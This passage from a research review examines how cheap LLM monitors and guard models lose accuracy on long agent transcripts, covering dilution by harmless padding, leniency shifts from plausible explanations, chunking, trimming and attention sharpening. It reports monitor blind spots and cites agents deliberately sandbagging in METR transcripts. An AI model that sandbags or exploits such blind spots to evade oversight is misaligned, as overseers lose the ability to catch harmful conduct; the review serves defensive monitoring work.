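| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek | From no change to a gain of 9 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B), Qwen-2.5 72B | Losses of up to 39 points |

The two models that failed were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than guessing on long ones. Neither their short-session scores nor their size predicted this. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B are almost the same size, but only Qwen failed. GPT-4o-mini, the cheap commercial model in the group, did not fail.

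Xu calculated most scores from 80 leaks and 80 harmless cases, so chance can move a score near 90% by about five points. The gains are weak evidence that longer sessions help, but a loss of 39 points is far too large to be chance. Format drift may have contributed to the large drops, because Xu scored conditions even when up to half of the verdicts were unreadable.

The instructions affected the monitors' scores more than a moderate increase in length did. With both runs and the rule telling them what to compare, the monitors averaged 90.0% on single-turn sessions and 86.3% on 16-turn sessions. With both runs but no rule, they averaged 65.8% and 55.9%, so the rule raised the 16-turn average by about 30 points.

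Xu's task is narrower than most monitoring. The monitor has to find one value in each of two texts and check whether the values match, which is closer to the retrieval tests than to judging an agent's conduct. A program generated the sessions from templates, and they were probably much shorter than Martin and Roger's. The result is mainly useful as a warning that an average over several monitors can hide the ones that fail.

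### Transcripts that agents actually produced

Adding filler to a transcript keeps the harmful part constant, but the result may not resemble a real long session. Agents' own transcripts are realistic, but the long ones differ from the short ones in more than length, because agents take more steps on harder tasks and when they get stuck.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of agents that carry out tasks on websites. Experts had decided whether each attempt succeeded, and three automatic judges then tried to do the same. The table gives the share of successful attempts that each judge recognised as successful. The longest group also includes attempts that reached a length cap:

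| Judge | Shortest third | Longest third | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 47.7% | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% | 52.0 |
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% | 65.8 |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o monitored short transcripts almost equally well, and GPT-4o-mini's performance dropped less on long ones. This comparison comes closest to testing two monitor sizes on natural transcripts of different lengths.

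But the judges were looking for success, not harm. They failed to recognise most of the long attempts that had succeeded, which for a monitor that flags bad work would be false alarms rather than misses. The figures also leave out how well the judges recognised failures, and a judge that had become stricter about everything would show the same decline. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun the analysis, and they don't claim that length caused the drop. They have planned an experiment to test whether it did but haven't run it yet.

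Errors that change with length also distort estimates of how often agents misbehave. An operator who knows a monitor's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* can estimate the true share of harmful transcripts from the share that the monitor flags:

harmful share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Suppose 1% of transcripts are harmful, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on short ones. If its recall falls to 60% on long transcripts and its false-positive rate stays the same, it flags 2.58% of them. Putting that figure into the formula with the error rates from short transcripts gives a harmful share of 0.66%. An agent that works in long sessions would seem a third safer than an equally harmful agent that works in short ones.

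Ameur and colleagues derive the general formula for this bias. In the website data, errors in agents' estimated success rates ranged from −18.6 to +9.7 points when the correction used error rates measured on other agents.

### Does a larger judge cope better with natural transcripts?

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 transcripts from agents working on four existing benchmarks. People labelled each of the agents' 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, and 20 models tried to reproduce the labels. Every model did worse on the longest quarter of the transcripts from each benchmark. Accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points on individual steps and by 10.8 to 21.7 points on identifying the first wrong step.

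Fan and colleagues report that leading models generally lost less than small open ones, but they don't give the losses by model size. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, losing a lot when it answered directly but staying fairly stable when it reasoned first.

Part of these losses may come from the kinds of steps in long transcripts. On three of the four benchmarks, failed attempts were longer than successful ones and contained many more wrong steps. The models tended to label too many steps as correct, so they would do worse on failed attempts of any length. Finding the first wrong step also gets harder with more steps to choose from.

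The scores for whole benchmarks give another view of size. This table compares two models from each of two families, with the benchmarks in order of average length. The second and third columns are rough averages calculated from the published statistics:

| Benchmark | Steps per transcript | Steps labelled correct | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
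| HotpotQA | 4 | 53% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 34.6% | 46.3% |
| GAIA | 7 | 38% | 44.0% | 48.3% | 26.8% | 36.6% |
| BFCL | 10 | 77% | 65.8% | 72.4% | 61.2% | 64.6% |
| τ²-Bench | 14 | 66% | 59.2% | 67.2% | 61.1% | 56.9% |

The two families show opposite trends as transcripts grow. The larger Qwen model goes from 0.8 points behind the smaller one on the shortest transcripts to 8 points ahead on the longest, while the larger Llama model goes from 11.7 points ahead to 4.2 points behind. A researcher who tested only one family could have concluded either that size helps more on longer transcripts or that it helps less.

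The mix of labels seems to matter more than transcript length. All four models did worst on GAIA, which has the fewest correct steps, rather than on τ²-Bench, which has the longest transcripts. A judge that labelled every step "correct" without reading it would score about 77% on BFCL, higher than any of the four models.

Fan and colleagues note that an earlier version of Qwen3-4B lost 22.8 points between HotpotQA and GAIA, while Gemini 3 Flash lost only 2.9, and they take this as a sign that small models struggle with long, complex tasks. But the judge that always answers "correct" would lose about 15 points between the same two benchmarks, so a small model with a strong bias towards "correct" could lose most of those 22.8 points even if the longer transcripts were no harder for it to follow.

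### Size without length

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the largest recent comparison of monitors, found that bigger models did clearly better, but it didn't test the effect of transcript length. Researchers inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions into real coding sessions. Sixteen models then rated the severity of the failures in 2,904 transcripts on a scale of 1 to 10.

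The main measure was how well a model's ranking of the transcripts matched a reference ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 0.89. Three smaller models scored much lower: GPT-5.4 Mini 0.72, Claude Haiku 4.5 0.69 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.67. Reasoning added 0.06 to 0.09 for the small models and almost nothing for the large ones, so the small models still scored lower.

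The small models also failed in different ways. Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't flag violations. GPT-5.4 Mini found them but treated them as minor. Flash-Lite tended to score how well the agent had done its task, which it wasn't instructed to do. A cheap model can still be a reasonable choice. Apollo Research recommends Gemini 3 Flash as a low-cost monitor at about $0.04 per transcript, compared with $0.42 for Opus 4.8.

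The reference scores came from other models that were given information about the inserted failures, so a monitor could score well partly by sharing those models' biases. The researchers checked 100 of the reference scores by hand and agreed with 99.

Apollo Research examined the length of each monitor's explanations. The averages ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 characters, and longer explanations were no more accurate. Apollo didn't break the results down by transcript length, so a small model's lower score could come from losing track of long sessions or from poor judgement at any length.

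### The comparison nobody has published

None of these studies measures how well several sizes of one model family detect harm in natural transcripts of different lengths. The two closest, one by Ameur and colleagues and one by Fan and colleagues, measure success and the quality of individual steps.

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer transcripts make monitors worse within one model family, using seven Claude models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus tiers. The monitors reviewed an agent that read a user's email and paid the user's debts, and rated how suspicious its conduct was on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers lengthened the transcripts from under 10,000 to over 50,000 tokens, mostly by inserting harmless searches. For three of the four kinds of violation, this filler made up more than half of the longest transcripts.

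Each harmful transcript was paired with an almost identical harmless one. On short transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the harmful versions clearly higher scores for some of the violations. Above 50,000 tokens, the average difference almost disappeared. That length is much shorter than in Martin and Roger's tests, and Sonnet is not the small model in the Claude family.

Yang and colleagues show the other models' scores only in charts and don't analyse whether Haiku lost more than Opus. For one kind of violation, that comparison would mean little because Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge between 80% and 100% of the transcripts at every length, leaving few verdicts that length could affect.

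Apollo Research may already have most of the data for a better test. Its monitors include several tiers from each of three companies, they all read the same transcripts, and most of each transcript is real work. The transcripts could be split by length into three groups of 968. If a third of each group were serious enough to flag, a recall of 80% would be accurate to within about four points, enough to detect losses as large as Flash Lite's. The groups would need a similar mix of failure types and severity, or the comparison would have the same weakness as the other studies of natural transcripts.

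## Does length make a monitor more lenient or more suspicious?

A longer context can make a monitor more lenient or more suspicious, and the content of the added text seems to matter more than its length. Harmless padding made most guard models flag both harmful and harmless text less often. Detailed accounts of how an AI did its work made some judges reject more work, including correct work. Neither change shows by itself that a monitor has become worse at telling harmful text from harmless text.

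### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a monitor can tell harmful texts from harmless ones and how readily it flags texts. Suppose a monitor gives each text a suspicion score and flags every text above a threshold. Harmful texts score higher on average, but some harmless texts score higher than some harmful ones, so any threshold misses some harmful texts, flags some harmless ones, or both.

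In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of harmless and harmful texts follow bell curves of equal width. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If the averages are 0 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1, d′ is 2. A threshold of 1.5 then gives a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 7%. Lowering it to 0.7 raises recall to 90% and the false-positive rate to 24%. Discrimination hasn't changed, but anyone who looked only at recall would think the monitor had improved.

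Researchers often see only a monitor's verdicts, but they can work backwards from its recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

d′ = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*f*)

threshold = −*z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. This threshold is the distance above the average harmless score. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formula for d′ but measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages and calls it the criterion. With either measure, a higher value means a more lenient monitor.

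Some apparent differences between monitors are probably differences in threshold. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that monitors with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (correlation of −0.54). Asking monitors to give evidence for their verdicts reduced misses on safety and permission violations but sharply increased false alarms.

### Guard models lost discrimination and became more lenient

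Llama Guard 3 became both worse at telling harmful text from harmless text and more lenient as inputs grew longer. In the *LongGuard* tests by Chen and colleagues, which surrounded short passages with harmless text, its recall fell from 66.1% at 256 words to 14.5% at 32,768 words, and its false-positive rate fell from 7.9% to 1.8%. By the formulas, d′ dropped from 1.83 to 1.05 and the threshold rose from 1.41 to 2.11.

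We can estimate how much each change contributed. If only the threshold had moved, recall would have fallen to about 39%. If only discrimination had declined, it would have fallen to about 36%, which is also the recall we'd expect if an operator restored the original false-positive rate on long texts. The same calculation works for other guards that almost always gave readable verdicts:

| Guard model | d′ at 256 words | d′ at 32,768 words | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Estimated long-text recall at the original false-positive rate |
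|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 1.83 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 14.5% | 36% |
| NemotronReasoning-4B | 1.99 | 1.25 | 77.2% | 14.6% | 50% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 2.09 | 1.09 | 88.4% | 44.5% | 58% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 1.84 | 0.77 | 91.9% | 50.3% | 63% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 2.19 | 1.24 | 87.9% | 33.5% | 59% |

Restoring the original false-positive rate would recover 30% to 57% of the lost recall, depending on the guard. In Google DeepMind's test with cyberattack requests, d′ fell from about 3.7 to 2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but barely changed for the next model up, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

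These estimates assume the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory without this assumption, but that version needs more than one pair of error rates per monitor. Qwen3Guard allows a rough check because it has a "controversial" label. Counting that label as safe instead of unsafe is like raising the threshold, so d′ should stay the same if the assumption holds. At 256 words, d′ is 2.19 when the label counts as unsafe and 1.96 when it counts as safe, so the assumption isn't quite right. But d′ falls by a little over 0.9 either way, so the loss of discrimination doesn't depend on how we count the label.

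Each of these guards follows the same rule at every length, so its scores most likely changed rather than its threshold. Padding made harmful passages look safer, and it probably did the same for harmless passages that sound dangerous. In all eleven sets of results with almost no unreadable verdicts, the false-positive rate was lower on the longest texts than on the shortest. The other four sets had too many unreadable verdicts to show a clear trend.

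### Detailed accounts of work can raise suspicion

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a shift in the opposite direction. They asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as good food and a low price. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement, and the prompt always included a customer review that revealed the error. They then added an account of how the assistant had supposedly reached its choice. The shortest account had four steps, and the longest had eight and included a claim that the assistant had double-checked a requirement.

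The models caught nearly every error with or without these accounts, but they rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts became more detailed:

| Account of the assistant's work | Errors caught | Correct work rejected | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 |
| Detailed, with a claim of double-checking | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 |

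The increase in false alarms is clear, but the d′ figures are less certain because the models missed so few errors that one or two verdicts can change d′ noticeably. They missed 1.4% of errors (about four out of 285) when given no account, and none when given the detailed ones. The test also used only 19 restaurant tasks, all with the evidence in plain view, so it can't show whether a detailed account would help hide an error that was harder to find.

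The five models in this average also differed widely, and none of them is small. False alarms rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3 27B. For two Claude Opus models they rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, but with only 19 tasks, these increases can't be distinguished from chance.

One easily fixed cause of false alarms was that the reviews didn't name the restaurants they described. In about 60% of false alarms, the model's output mentioned being unable to match reviews to restaurants. Labelling each review cut Qwen3-Next's false alarms with the longest account from 96% to 65%. But false alarms still rose with the level of detail, apparently because some models counted a requirement as failed whenever no review confirmed it.

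Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the claims of checking caused the shift, not length alone. They point out that the longest account led to no more false alarms than the slightly shorter one. This is suggestive, but those two accounts differ by only one step, and the larger increases in false alarms came with larger increases in length. Settling the question would require testing equally long accounts without claims of checking.

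Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. With a detailed account instead of none, the monitor catches 1.4 percentage points more of the errors but rejects 21 points more of the correct work. If half of all recommendations are wrong, this is worthwhile only when a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 1 in 1,000 is wrong, a missed error would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful.

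In the study by Han and colleagues, judges rejected more error-free plans when they reviewed more actions at once. This doesn't measure the effect of prompt length, because the reviews covering more actions left out the results of those actions and used fewer prompt tokens.

### A finished check can make a judge more lenient

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, separated the effects of content and length more carefully. Three open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters looked for errors in solutions to maths problems. Before some of these tasks, the researchers added a finished exchange in which the model had checked a different solution and then repaired it. For comparison, they added an exchange of the same length about something else.

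The finished check lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with the unrelated exchange, in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings of the instructions. With the main wording, adding the unrelated exchange changed false alarms by at most 1.6 points, so the added length didn't cause the drop. But the test covers only one added exchange, not the tens of thousands of tokens in an agent's transcript.

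The threshold moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations. d′ didn't detectably change in any, though Mazaheri and Mazaheri note that their test was only half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in the threshold. With the main wording, Ministral 3 14B's false-positive rate fell from 69.1% to 62.6%, while the share of faulty solutions it caught fell only from 96.9% to 95.7%. That was probably an improvement, since a manual check of 50 of its original false alarms found that 41 were plainly wrong. For a monitor that already has few false alarms, the same shift could do more harm than good.

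The result doesn't apply to every model. The researchers chose these three because their false-alarm rates responded to changes in the instructions. Two Gemma models didn't respond, so the researchers left them out of the main results. For one of them, the finished check raised the false-alarm rate by 1.6 points.

### Weak and strong judges can move in opposite directions

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests how seeing the reasoning behind an answer affects a judge's verdict. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Qwen3-8B and other models then judged each answer with and without its reasoning.

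The paper reports mistakes as shares of all answers. Dividing them by the number of wrong or right answers gives the judges' error rates:

| Judge | Wrong answers caught, without and with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without and with reasoning | d′, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23%, 8% | 10%, 3% | 0.5, 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, 14% | 16%, 4% | 1.0, 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55%, 77% | 9%, 25% | 1.5, 1.4 |
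| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71%, 92% | 9%, 44% | 1.9, 1.6 |

The two small judges became much more lenient when they saw the reasoning, and the two large ones became more suspicious. Tu and colleagues describe the strong judges as more selective and report that Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But about three quarters of the answers were wrong, so rejecting more answers, right or wrong, was enough to raise accuracy. d′ did not rise for any of the four judges, and the declines are too small to be sure of, since only 116 answers were right.

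A judge's strength also depends on which model's work it is reading. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers. A cheap monitor may therefore be especially likely to become lenient when it reads a leading model's explanations, although this experiment used factual questions rather than records of harmful conduct.

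### What decides the direction?

The content of the added text can reverse the effect. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were correct. When a plausible explanation was added, the models' rejection rate fell on average by 12.7 points for wrong answers and 10.7 points for right ones. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, didn't clearly change. An explanation for a different question made all 14 models stricter and raised their rejection rate for right answers by 30.7 points. Generic text that supported no particular answer made the models slightly more likely to reject answers.

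Tu and colleagues found something similar when they inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of an answer's reasoning. Qwen3-8B then accepted 61% of answers, down from 91%, and GPT-4o accepted 18%, down from 49%. The judges were stricter with the longer reasoning, probably because it no longer fitted together.

A judge's earlier verdicts can also influence its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgements about code, forum comments and meals after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers shifted the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points, and 5 of them had as much effect as 50. Temkit describes this as a shift towards the earlier answers, but by the formula printed in the paper, the reported figures would mean a shift away from them. A shift towards earlier answers can't fully explain Mazaheri and Mazaheri's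 result, because Ministral became even more lenient after a check that had found an error.

Smaller models often shift more, but not always. Cai and colleagues tested three families of open models in several sizes. In each family, the largest model's rejection rate for wrong answers fell the least when it saw a plain explanation. For Qwen3-VL, the rate fell 40 points at 2 billion parameters, 23 at 8 billion and 18 at 32 billion. But for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap commercial model, the rate rose 10 points when it saw the explanations. In Temkit's study, the shift was twice as large for GPT-4.1 Nano as for GPT-5.2, but only slightly larger for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Claude Opus 4.6.

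Training on short texts probably contributes to the guard models' problems, but it doesn't fully explain why they become lenient. The six guards that Chen and colleagues examined showed no general shift towards "safe" on long texts that repeated the harmful passage, even though these were as unlike the short training examples as texts padded with harmless filler. The filler therefore seems to be the main reason for the shift in these guards. In some other guards, unfamiliar length may do more to reduce the ability to tell harmful text from harmless text.

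### What recalibration can repair

If a longer context has only moved the threshold, an operator can fix the problem by choosing a separate threshold for each range of lengths. If the monitor has also become worse at telling harmful text from harmless text, a new threshold only trades misses for false alarms. To catch 66% of harmful passages again at 32,768 words, Llama Guard 3 would have to flag about 26% of harmless texts, compared with 7.9% at 256 words.

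Detectors of AI-written text show the same limit, although for them short texts are the hard ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, set each detector's threshold on texts of 200 tokens, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%, and then used it on shorter texts. They also tried setting a new threshold for each length:

| Detector | Length | False-positive rate with the 200-token threshold | Recall with a threshold set for that length |
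|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 200 tokens | 6.8% | 59.1% |
| Binoculars | 10 tokens | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| Log-likelihood | 200 tokens | 5.8% | 36.3% |
| Log-likelihood | 10 tokens | 1.0% | 3.7% |

With the fixed threshold, the same change in length made Binoculars flag text far too often and the log-likelihood detector not often enough. Using a separate threshold for each length brought the average false-positive rate back to about 5% at every length, but neither detector could catch much with only 10 tokens of text.

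Recalibration also requires confidence scores that differ between correct and incorrect judgments. Gemma 3 27B's confidence averaged 75.6 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a restaurant recommendation and 91.3 when it correctly accepted one, so an operator could send its less confident rejections to a person. Qwen3-Next's averages were 94.4 and 94.9, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying false alarms.

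An operator can set a monitor's threshold using only harmless texts, but also needs harmful ones to find out whether the monitor has become worse at telling the two apart. Balanced accuracy, which Xu used for longer agent sessions, isn't enough to show this, because a monitor that stopped flagging anything would get 50% even if its underlying scores still separated harmful from harmless cases perfectly.

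The harmless texts have to resemble the monitor's real traffic in more than length. Janga and Zhan set one log-likelihood threshold for a mixture of 50-token texts. The overall false-positive rate was close to the intended 5%, but it was 13.2% for Wikipedia passages and 0.8% for news articles.

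## What keeps a cheap monitor reliable on long input?

If harmless text in a long input makes the harmful part harder to detect, an operator can give the monitor less text at a time. Splitting long texts into pieces restored most of the performance that six guard models had lost, but each extra piece is another chance for a false alarm. Other remedies trim the text, change the monitor, or use a probe to check most inputs with almost no compute.

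### Splitting the text into chunks

In the *LongGuard* study, Chen and colleagues used chunking to reverse the dilution they had measured. They first ran a guard on the whole text. If it returned "safe", they split the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard on each chunk, and flagged the text if the guard flagged any chunk.

They also tested fixed chunk sizes. With 256-word chunks, the averages over six guards with 7 or 8 billion parameters were:

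| Words in the text | Chunks | F1, whole text | F1, chunks | False-positive rate, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 4,096 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 28% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 39% |
| 32,768 | 128 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 45% |

Chunking almost eliminated the effect of length on F1. But F1 makes the false alarms look less serious than they are, because 58% of these texts were harmful. On a service where 1 text in 1,000 is harmful, the 128-chunk version would flag nearly half of all traffic.

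Chen and colleagues then chose the best chunk size for each guard and length, and ran the guards on five sets of long texts. Scores rose by 22 points on average. The two Nemotron guards gained 40 points each and Llama Guard 3 gained 26. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, which had handled long text better to begin with, gained 2 and 0. Two of the five sets contained only harmful texts, so extra false alarms could not lower the scores on them.

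YuFeng-XGuard gained 23 points from chunking, and about four fifths of that gain came from one set of texts full of demonstrations. The model had given unreadable answers to most of these texts, but it caught all of them when they were split into chunks. Chunking can therefore also prevent format drift, presumably because a short chunk contains too few demonstrations to disrupt the answer's format.

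The guard reads a text once as a whole and again in pieces, and each piece needs its own copy of the instructions. This took 1.4 times as many tokens as a single reading on the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many on the longest.

Chunking can save money where long prompts cost more per token, as they do with Claude Haiku 5.5. If a monitor has 4,000 tokens of instructions and a 200,000-token transcript to read, a single prompt costs about 10 cents. Ten chunks of 20,000 tokens cost 2.4 cents, even though the monitor reads the instructions ten times. With 1,000-token chunks, it would read the instructions 200 times and the saving would disappear.

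### Chunking real agent transcripts

Chunking also helped a cheap general model find harm in real agent transcripts. A 2026 experiment used GPT-4.1 mini to review 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens, collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In 260 of them, the agent was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. Most of these agents had been instructed to sandbag, but the monitor did not see those instructions.

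GPT-4.1 mini gave each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 100, first as a whole and then in chunks of 20 messages. The highest chunk score counted as the score for the whole transcript. Among the transcripts the monitor had missed when scoring them whole, chunking caught about 93% of those in which the agent had solved only part of a problem, 86% of those in which it had imitated a weaker model, and 45% of those in which it had refused to work. Chunking made little difference for sabotage. The monitor missed only one transcript in chunks that it had caught whole.

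Chunking didn't help the monitor in two categories. It missed all 53 transcripts in which the agent reasoned about things its task didn't require, and all 17 in which the agent gave up although it could have continued. The monitor scored these transcripts near zero whether it read them whole or in chunks, so length was probably not the problem.

GPT-4.1 mini can take in a million tokens and finds planted facts perfectly at that length, but it still monitored much better when transcripts less than a sixth that long were split into chunks. This is further evidence that retrieval tests overstate how well a model can monitor.

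Chunking works best when the evidence fits into one chunk. When it is spread over many chunks, each may look harmless and the monitor can miss the pattern. Overlapping the chunks keeps short passages from being split, but it doesn't help with steps that are hours apart.

### What each extra chunk costs in false alarms

If a monitor flags a text whenever it flags any of *N* chunks, and wrongly flags each harmless chunk independently with probability *f*, then

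false-positive rate for the text = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

With 128 chunks, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per chunk becomes 12% per text, and a rate of 1% becomes 72%. To keep the rate per text at 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 chunk in 12,700.

Chen and colleagues found that the guards wrongly flagged 14% of harmless texts with one chunk and 45% of those with 128 chunks. If every chunk had independently carried a 14% risk, the guards would have flagged practically all the 128-chunk texts. The rate rose more slowly mainly because the 14% came from passages chosen to include innocent requests that sound dangerous, and each long text contained only one such passage among many chunks of Wikipedia.

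Between 16 and 128 chunks, false alarms increase by roughly one for every 400 extra chunks. That is still a lot for encyclopedia text that the researchers had already filtered, and ordinary traffic could easily produce more. In the GPT-4.1 mini experiment, however, chunking caused no false alarms on 293 harmless transcripts, so the true false-alarm rate there was probably below about 1%.

Smaller chunks caused more false alarms even when the number of chunks stayed the same. With 64 chunks per text, the guards wrongly flagged 35% of texts when the chunks had 512 words and 44% when they had 64 words. A very short excerpt may lack the context that would show it is harmless.

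An operator can raise the threshold for each chunk to bring false alarms back down, but this can leave recall lower than if the prompt had not been cut up. In Google DeepMind's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a d′ of about 3.7 on short requests and 2.7 on prompts of about a million tokens. On the long prompts, it caught 45% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Cutting each long prompt into 100 chunks of 10,000 tokens would restore the higher d′, but to keep the same overall false-positive rate, the model could wrongly flag only 0.002% of chunks. At that threshold, the bell-curve formulas predict a recall of about a third.

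By this estimate, splitting the input into 100 chunks would do worse than not splitting it. Ten chunks of 100,000 tokens would catch about 55% if d′ were still 3.7 at that length, which nobody has measured. The estimate is rough because it assumes independent chunks and depends on the far tails of the curves. But it gives operators a reason to use the largest chunks their monitor reads well instead of the smallest they can afford.

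### Removing what the monitor doesn't need

Trimming covers the whole session but leaves out parts of the record. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, leaves out the agent's prose and tool output.

Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because the requests were no longer in its input. Leaving out tool output also removes useful information. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, nothing in the classifier's input shows whether the agent found the job in a list or made it up.

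Trimming can also reduce the number of actions a monitor has to judge. In auto mode, file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, which checks only shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do real damage.

The best evidence that a trimmed monitor can handle longer sessions is a comparison with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer.

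Anthropic did not report how an untrimmed classifier would have done on those sessions, so trimming may not be the reason for the steady rate. The commands were also obvious, and a session with 50 permission requests can be much shorter than a day of an agent's work.

Trimming can't fix errors of judgement. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

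### Reminders, repeated checks and notes

The tests on coding transcripts padded with up to 800,000 tokens also included two changes to how the monitor reads. One inserted a reminder after each tool call to look for malicious actions, which helped large models find obvious harm but not subtler harm. The other ran the monitor repeatedly during the session so that it could catch actions while they were still recent, and more frequent checks caught more of them.

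Repeated checks get expensive if the monitor rereads everything each time. Checking a 500,000-token session every 10,000 tokens takes 50 checks and 12.75 million tokens, about 25 times as many as a single reading. At Haiku 5.5's list prices, that costs about $6.16, compared with 25 cents for one reading, unless the provider discounts repeated text. Reading only the latest 20,000 tokens at each check would cost about 10 cents for the whole session, but the monitor would have the same blind spot as with chunking.

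Yang and colleagues found that on transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, ordinary monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than harmful ones. They suggest ledger-based monitoring instead. The monitor first extracts the relevant facts, such as which payments the user authorised, from the transcript into a ledger, and then judges the agent's conduct from the ledger.

If a small model first takes notes on the long text, the final judgement requires reading only those notes, so a stronger model could make it cheaply. Reading 2,000 tokens of notes with Claude Fable 5.2 costs 1.6 cents, compared with 40 cents for a 50,000-token transcript. But the small model still has to read the long text to write the notes, and the final judgement can't take into account anything they leave out.

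### Sharpening the monitor's attention

An operator who runs an open model can also change how the model distributes attention. Chen and colleagues did this by dividing the attention scores of selected heads by a number below 1, called the temperature, before softmax turned the scores into weights. They chose heads that had consistently focused on harmful passages in texts of every length. This method doesn't require knowing where the harmful passage is, unlike their experiment that multiplied attention to the passage directly.

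The earlier softmax example shows why sharpening can work. A relevant token whose score was 6 points above all the others had a weight of 0.09 in a prompt of 4,000 tokens and 0.012 in one of 32,000. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the lead to 12 points, which raises the weights to 0.98 and 0.84. However, sharpening raises the weight of whichever token has the highest score, so if a harmless token leads the relevant one by a point, that lead doubles too.

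With the best settings, sharpening raised the six guards' average F1 on the longest texts from 0.40 to 0.56, far less than the 0.78 they reached with chunking. Sharpening the same heads much more strongly, with a temperature of 0.1, lowered the score to 0.49. Sharpening caused fewer false alarms than chunking, raising the average false-positive rate over all lengths from 17% to 22%, compared with 29% for chunking. It also required less computation. The guard reads some texts twice, once normally and once with sharpened heads, which used at most about 1.8 times as many tokens as a single normal reading.

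### Training on longer transcripts

Fine-tuning could correct the mismatch between short training texts and long inputs, but a preliminary test was discouraging. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on real transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens with short harmful commands added. The model became much better at finding very similar commands, but its improvement on a different kind of harm was not statistically significant. It may have learned only to notice commands that looked out of place.

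The researchers also tried training the model to check long, computer-generated business logs against a spending policy, a substitute task that didn't require harmful transcripts. This helped slightly with the added commands but made the model worse at finding the other kind of harm. The results show that an operator has to test a fine-tuned monitor on kinds of harm that were not in its training data. They don't rule out fine-tuning, since they come from only two small training sets and from GPT-4.1, which isn't a small model.

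### How averaging hides a short signal from a probe

A probe reads the activations that a model already produces as it processes a text, so it adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model used as a monitor. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights to score that token, then averages the scores over the whole text.

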